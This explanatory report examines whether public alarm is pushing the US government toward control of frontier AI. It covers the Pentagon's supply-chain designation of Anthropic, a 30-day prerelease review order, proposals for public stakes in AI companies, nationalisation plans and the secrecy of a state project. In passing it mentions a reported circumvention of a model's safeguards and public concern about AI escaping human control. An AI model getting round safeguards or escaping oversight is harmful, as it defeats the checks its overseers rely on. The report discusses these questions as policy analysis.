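The ranking is rough, since a government that owns 5 percent of a company without voting rights has less control than one that can block a release. These events support the relocation argument only if public fear caused them. Military need, rivalry with China or a wish to share in the profits could have caused them instead.

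### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the use of Anthropic's model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

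Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the next events from a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new wording, and Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March he declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Officials had reportedly also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, but they did not carry out the threat.

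Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August, a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse expects the court to agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

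The department had a military motive, since it wanted to use the model as it chose. It is less clear why it punished Anthropic instead of buying from another company. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, point out that it could have cancelled the contract. It may have wanted to warn other suppliers, or it may have needed Claude in particular. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that in early June, three months after Hegseth had called Claude a risk, the National Security Agency (part of the Defense Department) was using Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

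If public alarm mattered at all, it favored Anthropic, because the company was refusing uses of AI that many people fear. The Rainey Center's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* describes a survey in which more voters disapproved than approved of each government use of AI they were asked about.

The dispute also gave the government little control over Anthropic. By May the company's revenue was running at nearly $47 billion a year, so the whole contract was worth less than half a percent of that. The ban extends to defence contractors' work for the department, which may cost Anthropic more than losing the contract. Still, Anthropic kept its terms and went on releasing models, while the department began removing Claude from its own systems.

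### Thirty days before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before releasing them. Officials test the models on classified benchmarks and promise to keep company information confidential. The order rejects any licensing scheme, so a company may legally refuse the review.

*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects the order to unease among Trump's supporters. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, had been attacking AI companies on his show for months, and Republican strategists were worried by polls on AI. The Cairo Review puts more weight on Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software.

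Both could have contributed, but public fear is a poor explanation for the order's weakness. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 81 percent of Americans wanted the government to be able to block the release of an AI system that posed a risk, and the order does not give it that power. Trump had backed out of signing a reportedly stronger version a few weeks before this one, and nobody has publicly explained why.

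The government was more forceful over Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public. It temporarily restricted access to the model because it believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted officials. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad restriction. Fear of one technical flaw clearly drove this decision, but the fear was among officials and at a cloud company rather than among the public.

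Several executives now reportedly believe the government expects early access to their models, whatever the order says. The review may be less voluntary than it looks, because a company will hesitate to refuse a government that can restrict its models and cancel its contracts.

### Half the shares, or five percent

On the day Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to Americans and use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who thinks the bill would violate the constitutional rule against taking private property without compensation.

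Three days later Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies too. Sam Altman had already been privately suggesting a public stake to officials for some time, and OpenAI had published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund" in April. By July he was reportedly proposing that each leading company give up a 5 percent stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The administration would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares (Fortune, 2026). There are no reports of a frontier company handing over any shares so far.

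The best evidence that public hostility is changing government policy is Trump's remark that people would like AI better if they could benefit from its success (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). But his administration had already acquired stakes in roughly 20 companies, including mining and chip firms that few people feared, so he might have wanted shares in AI companies anyway.

Alarm may explain better why the companies are willing. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that giving up a small stake could cost an AI company less than punitive regulation, an antitrust case or a public backlash. But the stake might not earn much goodwill. Five percent of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion, or about $150 for each American, which would do little to reassure someone who expects to lose a job.

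A small government stake would leave the research in the same laboratories under the same managers. It could even weaken restrictions, because the government would lose money whenever it restricted a company it partly owned. Kalash therefore wants a separate fund to hold the shares, with few or no votes and no say over what models produce. But Sanders wants to stop companies from doing dangerous things, and a fund without votes could not do that.

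Even a tiny stake in a company can give a government power over it if the stake comes with special rights. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, notes that the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, before most of the backlash, Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, the nearest thing to a state AI laboratory. It joins the supercomputers and scientific data of the 17 national laboratories into one AI system for research. The order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project and described a race for global technological dominance. Rivalry with China and a wish to speed up science motivated it, and there is no sign that public alarm played any part.

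The government worked with the companies rather than trying to replace them. The following month, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to take part. The national laboratories will use AI to study materials, fusion and other subjects, while companies continue to build the strongest general models.

Governments in other countries also get involved in AI without pressure from a frightened public. In surveys, people in China report far less worry about AI than people in the United States, yet the Chinese state has much more influence over its AI companies. It registers their models, directs computing power and guides the companies through national plans. The Cairo Review calls this "steering" and argues that Beijing has little reason to seize a laboratory, because the best researchers might leave. India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a company that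 has used publicly funded computing power. Kalash attributes such moves to a wish not to depend on private or foreign technology.

### Do people want the government to own AI?

In June, Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about the 50 percent share transfer. A random half read that Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and 64 percent of them supported it. The other half read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 69 percent of them supported it. The gap is about the size of the margin of error, so naming Sanders may not have affected support.

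Support for public ownership depends heavily on how pollsters describe it. In August 2025, only 23 percent of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to take a significant stake in a private company, according to Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025). Verasight asked about a fund "owned by the American public", which sounds more appealing than government ownership. Alarm about AI may also explain some of the gap, but the two polls differ in too many ways to tell how much.

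Party loyalty also affects support for public ownership. After the Trump administration took a stake in Intel, The Washington Times (2025) reported a poll in which 83 percent of Republicans favoured the idea and 51 percent of Democrats opposed it. A year later, the People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) found that Democratic voters supported public ownership and operation of AI by a wide margin. An advocate of nationalisation commissioned the second poll.

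Ownership is also less popular than some other responses to AI. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested 79 economic policies and gave people short arguments for and against each. Job retraining and similar policies did significantly better than ownership schemes.

People seem to trust the government slightly more than AI companies, but they don't seem to trust it much. In the Verasight survey, 49 percent thought the government should have the final say in disputes over safety, 15 percent preferred the companies, and the rest were unsure. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52 percent of voters saw big technology companies as the greater threat to the country's future, while 47 percent chose big government. In 2019, 58 percent had chosen government and 35 percent technology companies.

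Competition with China motivated the public less than it motivated officials. Of Verasight's respondents, 25 percent were very concerned about falling behind China, compared with 46 percent who were very concerned about AI escaping human control.

### Gradual control, a crash project or a public utility

Supporters of the soft nationalisation thesis expect the American government to gain control of frontier AI step by step. In the Cairo Review's version, officials first require information about models and large computing sites. They then gain a say over training and release. Later they bring the companies into classified work and claim priority access to their computing power. Outright seizure comes only if these steps fail or a crisis strikes.

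The Cairo Review lists four things that could speed up AI's move into government hands: a model with dangerous new abilities, a training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Public fear is not among them, so even if the thesis is right, it gives little support to the idea that alarm causes that move.

The thesis is also hard to disprove, because almost any new rule counts as a step towards state control. Regulators approve every new airliner design, but few people would say the government has nationalised Boeing. A stricter test is whether a company can refuse the government and keep operating. Anthropic did so in its dispute with the Defense Department, but it seems to have had less choice over Fable 5.

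Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to start its own project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because private companies could not protect the technology from Chinese spies. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the companies might stay separate and work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so his forecast is closer to soft nationalisation than people often assume. It differs mainly in speed, and it still has a year or two to come true.

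Others want nationalisation for the public's sake. The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for it because he thinks AI is too dangerous to leave to a few rich owners. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors. If OpenAI and Anthropic fail, they say, the government should turn the companies' research teams into national laboratories and run their data centres like water or electricity utilities. Under their plan, Congress could limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public, and the laboratories would no longer race one another.

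This plan would slow AI as well as bring it into government. It depends on a collapse that has not happened. Investors are still funding AI, and in June Anthropic was approaching its first profitable quarter. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers on civil service scales and let those who are dissatisfied leave, so any surviving private company could hire the best of them.

Free-market groups oppose all these plans. Huddleston and DeHaven object that the government would become a shareholder in companies it also regulates and buys from. They say officials might go easy on a company the government partly owned, or favour it over newer rivals. They also worry that a government with power over chatbots could suppress criticism of itself. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* makes a similar complaint and adds that AI companies themselves are helping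 to design the new arrangements.

R Street compares government control of AI to the past regulation of American airlines. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airlines' routes and fares, came to protect existing companies from competition. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter put in charge of the board, concluded that the only solution was to abolish it. R Street expects officials who control AI to protect favoured companies in the same way and to make the industry less inventive.

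The conflict of interest is the hardest of these objections to answer, and Kalash accepts it but still favours small stakes. If R Street is right that state control stifles invention, AI work that moved into government would become less productive, so the move itself would slow AI down. R Street sees that as a drawback, though someone who fears powerful AI might welcome it.

### Would a pause put the military in front?

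Some opponents of a pause argue that stopping private laboratories would make military AI the most advanced in the world. That could happen only if the pause exempted the government, as Congress exempted foreign intelligence when it closed Total Information Awareness. A ban that also covered defence contractors would stop most of the people able to build advanced AI.

Even with an exemption, the result depends on whether the military could use the companies' staff and chips. The dispute over Claude suggests the Defense Department has no equally good model of its own. Suppose a defence project is a year behind the companies and advances at a quarter of their speed. If the companies stopped, it would need four years to reach the point where they left off. After that it would be the most advanced project, but progress at the frontier would be a quarter as fast as before.

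If the government instead hired the companies to continue in secret, the defence project would lead from the first day, and progress might hardly slow because the same engineers would be working for a new customer. The objection is therefore strong against a pause with a generous military exemption but weak against one that binds everybody. It also assumes that the government would want to continue, when a government frightened enough to stop its companies might be reluctant to build the same systems itself.

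### Chips, staff, money and secrecy

A government project without the companies would first need chips. Nvidia and Oracle are building a supercomputer called Solstice for the Energy Department at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That equals about 250,000 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion, or a little over a fifth of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Scientists in many fields will also want to use Solstice, so only part of its capacity would be available to a project building frontier models.

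A larger machine would be expensive. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including the chips. That is at least a quarter of the roughly $200 billion that, according to Schneier and Sanders, Congress spends on research and development each year. It is about half of what the United States spends on all its intelligence agencies. Congress could afford it in an emergency but would have trouble hiding it.

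Finding staff might be harder still. American civil servants on the ordinary pay scale earn less than $200,000 a year, while AI companies pay leading researchers millions. The contractors that run most of the national laboratories can pay more, though hardly that much. Researchers would also need security clearances, which often take more than six months and are generally unavailable to foreign citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Some have since become American citizens, but many would be unable to join a government project.

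It would be difficult to keep such a project secret. Epoch AI could assess Huawei's Horinger site from satellite pictures, and foreign governments have better satellites. Researchers can also reveal a project by disappearing from public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

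The government could hide what a data centre is used for more easily than it could hide the building. Amazon already runs classified computing services for American intelligence agencies. In November 2025 it announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on about 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for the government, some of it for top secret work. The government will still depend on Amazon for this capacity, even when the work is secret.

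Taking over an existing laboratory would save a government years, but it would face legal and practical obstacles. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. No court has decided whether a president can use the Defense Production Act to force a company to train a model. If officials took only a model's weights, rivals might overtake that system within months. Officials would need its developers to build the next one, and they could not force those researchers to come up with good ideas.

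A state project could therefore start quickly with the companies' cooperation, but would probably take several years without it. Secrecy would slow it further, as Gross found that it slowed wartime inventions.

### What outsiders could still check

Private laboratories let outsiders see some of their safety work. They publish test results when they release models, and OpenAI let METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face. AI company employees could sign July's open letter without breaking the law, and California could sue over an incident it had read about. But the companies choose most of what they disclose, and outsiders know little about the models that companies have not released.

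In a classified project, a few members of Congress, internal inspectors and evaluators with security clearances might see more than METR does now, but everyone else would see much less. Employees could go to prison for revealing a danger, and the government could ask a judge to dismiss a lawsuit on the grounds that it would expose state secrets. Stronger security might at least prevent a hostile country from stealing a dangerous model, which was one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a state project.

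Some safety work has already become less visible, even though the companies remain private. The government's prerelease tests are classified, and it published no evidence of the flaw during the Fable 5 dispute, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had overreacted or Anthropic had been careless. In the Verasight survey, 89 percent of people wanted companies to publish the safety tests of their most powerful systems. Many of them also wanted the government to have the final say, but they may not get both if officials decide in secret.

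Dangerous work can be done carefully even in secret. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors on submarines since the 1950s, often in secret, and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. But in December 1949, operators of the secret plutonium factory at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released a cloud of radioactive iodine to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production. People living nearby learned of it in 1986.
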